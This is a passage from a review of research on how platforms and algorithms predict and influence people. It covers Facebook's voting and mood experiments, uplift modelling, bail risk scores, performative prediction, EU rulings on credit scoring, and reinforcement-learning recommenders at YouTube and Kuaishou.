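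Epstein has gone much further, writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago economics publication, that Google "has likely been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. The experiments don't support this, because they measure what a biased ranking could do to people who rely on it and would have come out the same if Google's rankings had been neutral.

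### Facebook's experiments on voting and mood

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook and a team of political scientists ran an experiment to test influence on voting, which included every American adult who opened the site. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports that about 60 million people saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the friends' pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

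People can click a button without voting, so the researchers also matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with faces than among people who saw no message. People who saw the message without faces voted at the same rate as those who saw no message.

The researchers then estimated how far the effect spread. For each close friend who had received the message with faces, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. They calculated that the message had produced about 340,000 extra votes, 60,000 from people it had influenced directly and 280,000 from their friends and contacts.

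These estimates are not equally reliable. The direct effect comes from a simple randomised comparison, but it is small relative to its margin of error, with a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. The finding that the plain message had no effect is less certain still, because the data are compatible with an effect of half a point in either direction. Four fifths of the famous total depends on the estimate of spread, which depends on who counts as a close friend. Bond and colleagues chose the top fifth of friendships by frequency of interaction and called that cut-off arbitrary. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment in the 2012 presidential election, which again found a significant rise in turnout despite the many other appeals to vote that year, making it less likely that the first result was a fluke.

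Even a message that only encouraged people to vote, and moved one person in 250, could have been used to help one party. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, whom Epstein and Robertson cite, pointed out that Facebook could have shown it only to people who favoured that party, which he called "digital gerrymandering". Each recipient would see an innocent reminder, and the influence on the result would come entirely from the choice of who received it.

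Another Facebook experiment caused far more anger, though its effects were far smaller. For one week in January 2012, the company changed the feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread between users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, explain that software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. For some users, the software had a 10% to 90% chance of leaving out each positive post whenever they loaded the feed. For others it left out negative posts in the same way, and control groups lost a similar number of posts at random.

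When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When people saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. A friend reading the posts could not have noticed differences this small, but statistical tests could detect them because the study had hundreds of thousands of participants.

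It is also doubtful that the word counts measured mood. Someone whose friends are posting about bereavements may hold back a cheerful holiday story out of tact. The researchers replied to a version of this objection by noting that people wrote more positive words when negative posts were hidden, which imitation alone wouldn't explain. But tact might explain it. The largest change they reported was a 3.3% drop in the number of words written by users who saw fewer positive posts, which would clearly interest a company that ranks posts by expected engagement.

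None of the users knew about the experiment. According to the paper, everyone had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened an account. Cornell University, where two of the authors worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. After a public outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). It accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research, but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook may not have respected informed consent and the chance to opt out when it collected the data.

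Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, cited such ethical worries as a reason to study Twitter users without altering anyone's feed. This avoids the problem of consent but gives weaker evidence, because friends can share a mood for reasons unrelated to each other's posts. Facebook described its own study as one of its routine tests of ranking, and hiding the same posts for a week would have caused no outcry if the company had never published the results.

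### Making the effect the target

All these experiments measured averages. An average effect of 0.39 points on turnout mixes people who had already voted by post, people who would never vote, and a few for whom the reminder made the difference. If the aim is to change behaviour as cheaply as possible, messages to everyone outside those few are wasted. Uplift modelling is a set of methods for finding the people a message would change. It estimates the treatment effect, averaged over people with the same features x:

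τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here x is what the company knows about a person, such as age and past purchases, and E is the average. Y(1) and Y(0) are again the outcomes with and without the message, and each equals 1 if the person buys and 0 if not.

In *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Kadıoğlu and Michalský (2024) give the usual division of customers into four groups:

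| Group | With the ad | Without the ad | Effect of the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure things | Buys | Buys | 0 |
| Lost causes | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | 0 |
| Persuadables | Buys | Doesn't buy | +1 |
| Do-not-disturbs | Doesn't buy | Buys | −1 |

Companies that sell subscriptions worry about do-not-disturbs. *ML Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (Shteingart, Parush and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of customers who have been half thinking of cancelling and do so when the company contacts them to try to keep them.

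Only one of the two outcomes happens for each person, so nobody can observe which group that person belongs to. The average effect isn't enough to work out the size of each group either, because it equals the share of persuadables minus the share of do-not-disturbs. An effect of 2 percentage points could mean that the ad wins over 2% of people and puts off nobody, or that it wins over 12% and puts off 10%.

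Suppose a shop can afford to advertise to 1,000 people and has two groups of that size to choose from. In group A, 60% would buy without the ad and 62% with it. In group B, 5% would buy without it and 15% with it. A model that predicts who is likely to buy would select group A, where the ad adds 20 sales. An uplift model would select group B, where the ad adds 100.

The shop could easily miss its mistake. If it advertises to group A, 620 people see the ad and then buy, compared with 150 if it advertises to group B. If the shop credits the ad with every purchase that follows it, the worse campaign will look about four times as good. The shop could also lose money. If each ad costs 50 cents and each sale earns $10, an ad pays for itself only if it raises the chance of a sale by at least 5 percentage points. Advertising to group A costs $500 and earns an extra $200, while spending the same amount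 on group B earns an extra $1,000.

### Estimating uplift with two models

The most direct way to estimate uplift starts with a randomised campaign, in which some customers get an offer and others do not. An analyst trains one model on the customers who got the offer, to predict who buys, and a second model on those who did not. For a new customer, the estimated uplift is

chance of buying according to the first model − chance according to the second

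The company then ranks its customers by this difference and makes the offer to as many from the top as the budget allows.

Both models make errors, and subtracting one forecast from the other can add the errors together. Take someone from group A whose true chance of buying is 62% with the ad and 60% without. If the models predict 65% and 57%, each only 3 points off, the estimated effect is 8 points, four times too large. If they predict 59% and 63%, the estimated effect is negative and the person looks like a do-not-disturb. Analysts have developed alternatives, such as a single model that takes the offer as one of its inputs, and decision trees that divide customers directly by how much the offer changes their behaviour.

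Analysts have to test an uplift model on groups, because one customer's behaviour cannot show whether the prediction for that customer was right. They can score customers from a randomised campaign that was not used to train the model, take the tenth with the highest scores, and compare purchases between those who were randomly given the offer and those who were not. If the model works, the difference should be larger in this group than among customers with low scores.

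The method began in retail, and *Uplift Modeling* (Moraes, Proença and colleagues, 2023) traces the two-model approach to a 2002 paper on direct marketing by retailers. One of the few public datasets comes from Starbucks and covers 17,000 customers and ten promotional campaigns. Moraes and colleagues work at the travel site Booking.com, where they use uplift models to decide which customers should get a promotion, within a limit on total cost. A discount loses money if the traveller would have booked at full price. *Uplift Modeling* also lists Facebook, Amazon, Uber and the advertising company Criteo as users of the technique. Such companies have a great advantage over a shop with a mailing list, because every A/B test they run to evaluate a promotion also produces the data for training an uplift model.

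Political campaigns also adopted this approach. The journalist Sasha Issenberg reported that Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign had volunteers phone randomly selected voters, polled people afterwards to see whose views the calls had changed, and used the results to score other voters by how persuadable they were.

### When plain prediction finds better targets

Most advertisers target people by their predicted chance of buying rather than by the estimated effect of an ad on them. In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue that this is often sensible even when the goal is to change behaviour, despite what the example of groups A and B may suggest.

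They tested it on data from Criteo, which had shown an ad to a random 85% of nearly 14 million users. They trained one decision tree to estimate the effect of the ad, and an ordinary tree to predict who would buy without seeing it. The ordinary tree used only the people who had not seen the ad, so it had less than a sixth as much data and no information about how anyone responds to advertising. They used both trees to rank users left out of the training data, and estimated how many purchases would result from advertising to the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The ordinary tree did at least as well at every cutoff.

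One reason is that, in this data, the characteristics that predicted buying also predicted being affected by the ad. The other is that buying is much easier to predict than the ad's effect, which is small compared with the random variation around it. When the two are closely related, a precise estimate of buying can guide targeting better than a noisy estimate of the effect. With unlimited experimental data, the causal tree should do better, but that data is expensive because the company has to show or withhold ads at random.

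A decision about whom to target can also be right even when the estimate behind it is inaccurate. Suppose an ad is worth showing if it raises the chance of a sale by more than 1 point, and for some customer the true effect is 2 points. An estimate of 9 points is badly wrong but leads to the right decision, while an estimate of 0.5 points is much closer but leads to the wrong one. For the same reason, a model trained on skewed data can still choose well, provided the skew doesn't move its estimates across the threshold.

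Targeting people by their predicted chance of buying fails when the likely buyers are not the people the ad affects, as in groups A and B. Fernández-Loría and Provost say this approach can do badly in campaigns to retain customers, where some people leave because the company contacted them. The base rate of buying probably matters too. When hardly anyone buys, as with most online ads, the people with some chance of buying are also those with some chance of being persuaded. An ad can do little to raise the likeliest buyers' chance of buying when most people would buy anyway.

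Susan Athey, Niall Keleher and Jann Spiess analysed an experiment with more than 53,000 American college students, some of whom received reminders to renew their applications for financial aid. In one year, reminding everyone raised the share who filed early by 6.4 percentage points, from 37%. The reminders worked best on students with a middling chance of filing, and targeting those least likely to file, as many programmes do, was a poor policy. The researchers estimated that reminding a well-chosen half of the students would have produced about three quarters of the benefit of reminding everyone. A shop would use the same calculation to sell people something, but here the message served the interests of those who received it.

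The Criteo result makes it harder to separate systems that predict behaviour from systems that select for influence. An advertiser who ranks people only by their predicted purchases, without estimating the ads' effect, can still end up showing ads mostly to people whose behaviour the ads will change.

More recently, researchers have tried to combine the approaches. In *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models*, Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues (2024) use a small experiment to correct an existing predictive score. With plenty of experimental data, the score can serve as one input to a full model of the effect. With very little, they found it better to keep the predictive model's ranking and adjust only the sizes of the scores. The same people stay at the top of the list, but the company can better judge how far down the list the message stops being worth its cost.

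## Since 2015: how a classifier's score becomes a decision

### Where the cut-off comes from

An advertiser can rank its customers and work down the list until the budget runs out. A bank has to say yes or no to each applicant, so it needs a rule for turning a probability into an answer. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 100 and a default costs it 900. If p is the chance that an applicant repays, the expected profit from lending is

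100p − 900(1 − p)

If a repaid loan earns the bank 100 and a default costs it 900, lending is profitable on average only when the probability of repayment is above 0.9, so the bank should refuse someone with an 85% chance of repaying. If better debt collection cut the cost of a default to 300, the cut-off would drop to 0.75, and the same applicant with the same score would get the loan. The cut-off is always the cost of a default divided by the sum of that cost and the gain from a repaid loan, so it doesn't depend on the classifier.

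The rule assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the people who score 0.9 repay. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges, note that very few studies of the risk scores used in criminal courts report calibration. Calibration can be badly off when a score is used in a new place. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use when deciding on bail, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. According to Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, the rate of violent reoffending in some places that use the PSA is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases, so its cut-offs lead them to detain too many people.

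A bank's accounts show its own costs but not what a refusal costs the applicant. A court has no such figures for jailing a harmless person or releasing a dangerous one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice of threshold normative, and they suggest that strict and lenient judges differ partly because they disagree about which error is worse. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of a trial of the PSA, found that the PSA's recommendations might be needlessly severe unless one treats a new crime as a serious enough harm.

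### Umbrellas and rain dances

Uplift modelling treats a decision as worthwhile only if it changes what someone does. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, argued that many public decisions are different. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs a forecast of rain and has no need to know what causes it. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing brings rain. They write the value of a decision X as the sum of two parts:

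dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X)

Here Y is the outcome (rain) and π is the payoff. The first part is the direct benefit of the decision, which depends on Y and so requires a prediction. The second is the benefit of changing Y, which requires causal evidence. The second part is zero for an umbrella, because it doesn't affect the rain, and the first is zero for a rain dance, because it doesn't directly keep anyone dry.

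Their main example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Among 98,090 older Americans who had the surgery in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on earlier insurance claims to predict which patients were most likely to be in that group. They estimated that giving the riskiest tenth of operations to eligible patients of middling risk instead would avert 10,512 futile operations a year across the whole programme. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. As with the loan, whether that is a good exchange depends on how one weighs the two errors.

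Wang and colleagues reject the general argument. They reviewed real systems and found no case in which the best intervention could be chosen without a causal model. Predicting who will miss a court date, for instance, doesn't show whether jail, a reminder or a lift to the courthouse is the best response. They also dispute the surgery example.

### The missing outcomes of people who were refused

Bail became the main test of the idea. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares judges' choices with those of a model trained to predict which defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released. The comparison is hard because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Banks have the same problem because they never find out whether the people they refused would have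 repaid.

Using released defendants to estimate how similar jailed defendants would have behaved can be very misleading. Suppose judges release only one in ten defendants with long criminal records, choosing those who arrive in court with a supportive family. The database includes criminal records but not family support. Nearly all of those released behave well, so a model trained on the database predicts that defendants with long records pose little risk.

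The bail study avoided much of the problem because the court assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient one releases 90, of whom 18 miss court or are rearrested. The strict one releases 80, of whom 15 do. An algorithm can choose 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers can check its choices because they know how all 90 behaved. If 7 of those 10 are among the 18, the algorithm releases 80 people, as the strict judge did, but with 11 failures instead of 15. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved.

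In these simulations, the algorithm could cut crime, which here mostly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note the study's finding that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. The judges tended to be too lenient with high-risk people facing a minor charge and too harsh with low-risk people facing a serious one. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than the judges themselves, presumably because it copied their general tendencies without their inconsistency.

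Nobody handed release decisions to the algorithm, and the economist Ashesh Rambachan drew more cautious conclusions when he later analyzed the same data. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing their decisions where those mistakes occurred clearly improved results, but whether replacing every decision was better or worse depended on how one valued the two kinds of error.

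### When the forecast changes the result

The umbrella argument holds only if the decision doesn't affect the outcome. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied cases where it does. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their first example is a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

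Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed source of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the data that result when people live under the decisions of a model θ. A company that notices its model going out of date will usually retrain it on the newest data, and they write this as

θₜ₊₁ = the model with the smallest average error on D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back.

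Suppose, using invented numbers, that when a bank forecasts a default risk of r and sets its interest rate to match, the true risk becomes 10% + 0.5r. The bank starts with a forecast of 10%, learned when everyone paid the lowest rate. It raises the rate, and 15% of borrowers default. It retrains its model, forecasts 15%, raises the rate again, and 17.5% default. Each round halves the remaining distance to 20%, where the forecast stops changing because 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 20%.

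An auditor comparing forecasts with results would now find the model perfectly calibrated. But the interest rate that the forecast led to causes half the defaults, and collecting more data under that rate would not reveal this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected at a stable point provide no evidence against the model.

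Retraining settles in this example because each extra point of forecast risk adds only half a point of true risk. If it added more than one point, the forecasts would keep climbing. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is sufficiently smooth and curved. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

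Economists had faced an earlier form of this problem. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true if outcomes respond to it without sudden jumps. If the forecast and the outcome are both measured from 0 to 1, at least one forecast must then equal the outcome it causes.

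A stable forecast may not be the best one, even if the bank cares only about accuracy. In the loan example, the average squared error is 0.10 + 0.3r, which comes to 0.16 at the stable point. If the bank instead forecast no risk and charged everyone the lowest rate, 10% would default and the error would be 0.10. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error on the outcomes that follow from its own use. Retraining would lead the bank away from that model, because the first batch of data would show 10% of borrowers defaulting and the bank would raise its forecast.

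A company can predict well by fitting its model to people as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which they call steering. Steering happens to help the borrowers here, but it could as easily hurt them. In one example in the 2020 paper, the model with the lowest error exaggerates the differences between cases, because doing so pushes outcomes towards the extremes.

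The theory describes what could happen, but researchers still have to measure the size of the effect. The 0.5 above is made up, and the experiments in the original paper used real data with simulated responses. In practice, acting on a prediction can also make it wrong, as when drivers fill a road that a traffic service predicted would be empty.

### Measuring the power to steer

How much a company could gain by steering depends on how far people move when it changes its system. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turn this into a measure. For each action the company could take, such as deploying a different ranking model, they take the distance between what each person does now and what that person would do after the change, and average it over everyone. Performative power is the largest average the company could achieve:

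P = max over actions f of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) describes person u's behaviour now and z_f(u) describes it under action f. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum and each distance is an expected value.) If a video site could make half its users watch ten more minutes of political videos a day and the other half ten fewer, the average effect would be zero. But this action alone would give the site a performative power of at least ten minutes, because each distance measures the size of a change regardless of its direction.

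The effect of any single action gives a lower bound on a platform's power, so outsiders can learn about that power from experiments on how position affects clicks, without trying every possible action. Hardt and colleagues propose the measure for competition cases because it doesn't require defining the market or knowing the company's objective. They prove that a company with little performative power gains almost nothing from steering and may as well just learn from its data. In their simplified market, a monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most power, while two companies offering perfect substitutes can have none. Real platforms are seldom perfect substitutes, since people's friends and viewing histories don't move with them when they switch.

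The measure covers only the amount of change. A platform that persuaded everyone to go to bed earlier would score highly.

### What judges do with a score

A forecast affects a defendant only if the judge considers it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases. The judge could require cash bail or release people on a signed promise to return. The judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 75.5% when the judge had.

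The share of wrong decisions did not detectably change. Because of selective labels, the researchers could not count all the errors in either group, but they could still compare the groups. Random assignment means that both groups have about the same number of people who would behave well if released, so this unknown number cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it. Replacing the judge with a large language model was also worse.

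Other courts responded more strongly. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. This is probably mainly because following a recommendation gives a judge some protection from blame if a released defendant commits a violent crime, rather than because the recommendation provides useful information.

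Judges also choose which advice to follow. Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, partly to keep low-risk people out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. They detected no improvement in public safety or the incarceration rate. If judges had always followed the recommendations, fewer people would have gone to prison, but young people would have received longer sentences because the score counted youth as a risk. Some departures may therefore have been merciful, but others look worse, since Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the recommendations implied.

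Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied whether bail judges in a large American city made more accurate decisions when they overrode an algorithm's score. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it released the same share of defendants, so that the comparison measured skill rather than severity. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance.

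The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They seem to have made better use of facts it lacked, and said they considered defendants' mental health, drug use and money. The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address. They also became harsher with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Forbidding all overrides would improve most of these judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges.

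These findings seem to contradict the Dane County trial, where the judge did better than the algorithm. But the courts, tools and comparisons were different. The PSA did worse in Dane County largely because its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, whereas Angelova and colleagues held harshness constant.

Ordinary people in laboratory studies also rarely change their predictions after seeing an algorithm's. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants did so in only 7% of cases. The review concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing so far, and finds no sign that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, the scores' influence faded with time. Albright's result is a reason not to generalize from this, because a small average effect can hide a large effect on close cases.

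### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues think the problems start before a judge sees any score. They use the term predictive optimisation for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. The term excludes programs that check welfare claims against fixed rules and programs that copy how teachers grade essays. They collected 47 candidate systems and studied eight closely. They argue that the same seven flaws recur and that better engineering won't remove them.

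One flaw is that these systems often predict a stand-in for what their users care about. A health company's tool was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted patients' healthcare costs. People who have trouble getting treatment cost less, so the tool underrated their needs. People's lives are also hard to predict. Pretrial risk tools score between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of ranking accuracy, where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

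People need a way to challenge mistakes, and providing one uses up much of the money automation was supposed to save. In the Netherlands, an algorithm introduced in 2013 wrongly flagged 30,000 parents for welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data they could not contest. The government eventually resigned over the affair.

Wang and colleagues imagine a state that abolishes its minimum driving age and licenses anyone whose predicted accident risk is low. Families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who pass decide that they are safe drivers and take more risks, while those who fail can't find out why. Most readers would reject the scheme, and Wang and colleagues argue that existing systems seem more acceptable only because we are used to them. They want developers to justify each system before using it, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards.

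An obvious objection to refusing to use a score is that it leaves the decision to someone who may be worse at it. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict reoffending. Algorithms did about as well as people on one dataset and better on three others. People did especially badly without immediate feedback on each answer, and judges rarely get such feedback. In one experiment on bail, a simple rule using only two factors best described the decisions of three quarters of the participants. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased.

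This is a good reply to the complaint that scores are inaccurate, and the bail studies support it, but it is a much weaker reply to the complaint that scores are too narrow in what they predict. The bail study compared two ways of choosing whom to jail, and could not show whether jail was the right response. Angelova and colleagues found that the best judges were much more likely to set conditions such as drug treatment or counselling, which a ranking by risk would not include. Short formulas offer a middle course, since a clerk can work them out by hand, a defendant can read them, and they often predict about as well as machine learning. The case for putting the burden of proof on developers seems strongest where the system is secret and its users almost never depart from the score.

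### When the law treats a score as a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates credit scores, which estimate the probability that a person will repay a loan, and sells them to banks. A woman known in court papers as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

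Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

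In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court rejected the argument that only the bank made a decision, which would have placed the German credit agency SCHUFA outside the article. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every instance. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that the case was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22.

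The Court worried that if the score were treated as mere preparation, nobody would be able to explain it to the applicant. SCHUFA would not have to, because it had decided nothing, and the bank would have to but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how the score worked. The judgment also treats Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains, so a scoring company needs to fall under one of the exceptions. A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* explains that the Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law on scoring provides a valid exception. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, since the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

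The test therefore depends on how people use a score, which makes the evidence on overrides legally important. A lender that departed from the score as often as the Dane County judge departed from the PSA could argue that it did not draw strongly on the score, though the Court set no percentage.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on trade secrecy in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.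 In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that a fully automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

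## Since 2018: reinforcement learning and the reward for changing the user

A video app makes dozens of decisions about the same person in an evening, whereas a bank may decide about an applicant only once. Each of the app's decisions can affect how the person responds to the next. Yahoo's bandit left out this effect by treating every visit as independent. Reinforcement learning takes it into account because it trains a system to choose the series of actions that earns the largest total reward. By the end of 2018, YouTube had tested reinforcement learning on live recommendations.

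### Recommendation as a series of decisions

Engineers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process. The state is what the system has on record about a user at a given moment, such as recent videos, the user's responses to them and the time of day. The action is the item or list the system shows. The reward is a number computed from the response, such as minutes watched, after which the user moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the largest expected return:

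return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and engineers call the system myopic. If γ is 0.9, a click ten steps from now counts for about a third as much as a click now. The horizon is how far ahead the system counts rewards.

A recommender system's record of a user is always incomplete. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes two hypothetical students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she likes politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the photographs. The system represents both students by the same state, although an article on federal politics will probably interest only Alice.

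### YouTube's two systems

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe how YouTube used reinforcement learning to find candidate videos. One neural network condenses a user's history into a list of numbers, which serves as the state, and gives each of millions of videos a probability of being the next recommendation. The training method, REINFORCE, makes each past recommendation more probable in proportion to the reward that came after it:

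change in the policy ∝ R × ∇ log π(a|s)

R is the discounted reward from that recommendation onwards, π(a|s) is the probability of choosing video a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the adjustment that raises that probability fastest. Suppose a person watches a cooking video and a news clip for five minutes each, on different days. If they then watch another 40 minutes after the cooking video and another 10 after the news clip, the totals are 45 and 15 minutes, so the adjustment for the cooking video gets roughly three times the weight.

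YouTube could not let a half-trained policy choose videos for its users, so it trained the system on logs from earlier recommenders. Those logs contain far more examples of the videos those recommenders favoured. Chen and colleagues correct for this by weighting each example by π(a|s) ÷ β(a|s), where π is the new policy's probability of showing that video and β is the estimated probability that the old systems would have shown it.

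*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation that shows why the correction matters. Ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old system shows the worst item 10 times in 55 and the best once in 55. Without the correction, the new policy shows each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by its old frequency, so the two middle items each get about 14% of showings and the best item gets less than 5%. With the correction, the policy finds the best item.

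A full correction would also multiply by a ratio for every later recommendation and account for the different states the new policy would put users in. Chen and colleagues left both out because the product of these ratios varies wildly. Their system therefore roughly estimates the value of showing a video now and letting the old recommenders choose the rest, which limits how far ahead it can plan. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) restores some of the ratios, so that a video can also get credit for the follow-ups the new policy would choose.

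YouTube's live experiments found improvements, but the team tested each change against the version before it. As the economics survey points out, the effects of the separate stages cannot simply be added together.

A second YouTube system, SlateQ, dealt with the fact that people see several recommendations at once. There are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten videos from a thousand, so no system can learn a separate value for each list (or "slate"). Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, break the value of a list into the values of its items:

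value of list = Σ (chance that the user picks the item × long-term value of the item)

A list might have two videos. The viewer has a 60% chance of picking the first, which leads to 10 minutes of viewing in the rest of the session, and a 20% chance of picking the second, which leads to 30 minutes. The list is worth 6 + 6 = 12 minutes. If a less tempting video that also leads to 30 minutes took the first one's place, the chances might become a third for each video and a third for neither. The new list would be worth 20 minutes, even though the viewer would be more likely to pick nothing. The method assumes that a user picks at most one item and that only the chosen item affects what happens next, so a headline that someone reads and scrolls past has no effect in the model.

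Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ on YouTube's home page and report significantly more engagement than from myopic recommendations.

### Return visits and virtual gifts at Kuaishou

Kuaishou made return visits the main objective. Like X, it ranks videos by a weighted sum of predicted responses, but X's engineers choose one set of weights for everybody. In the system that Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, the weights are the action. At each request the policy sets eight numbers between 0 and 4, which determine how much watch time, likes, comments and five other responses count for this user at this moment. The objective is to minimise

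T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where each T is the time between leaving the app and opening it again. The discount factor is 0.95 and applies once per session, so the gap after the fifteenth session counts about half as much as the gap after the first. For someone who opens the app five times a day, the fifteenth session is only three days away.

People also come back, or stay away, for reasons unrelated to the feed, so the training compares each gap between visits with a predicted one. It uses separate policies for heavy and light users so that heavy users don't dominate. Because the main reward arrives hours late, the training also rewards watch time and interactions along the way.

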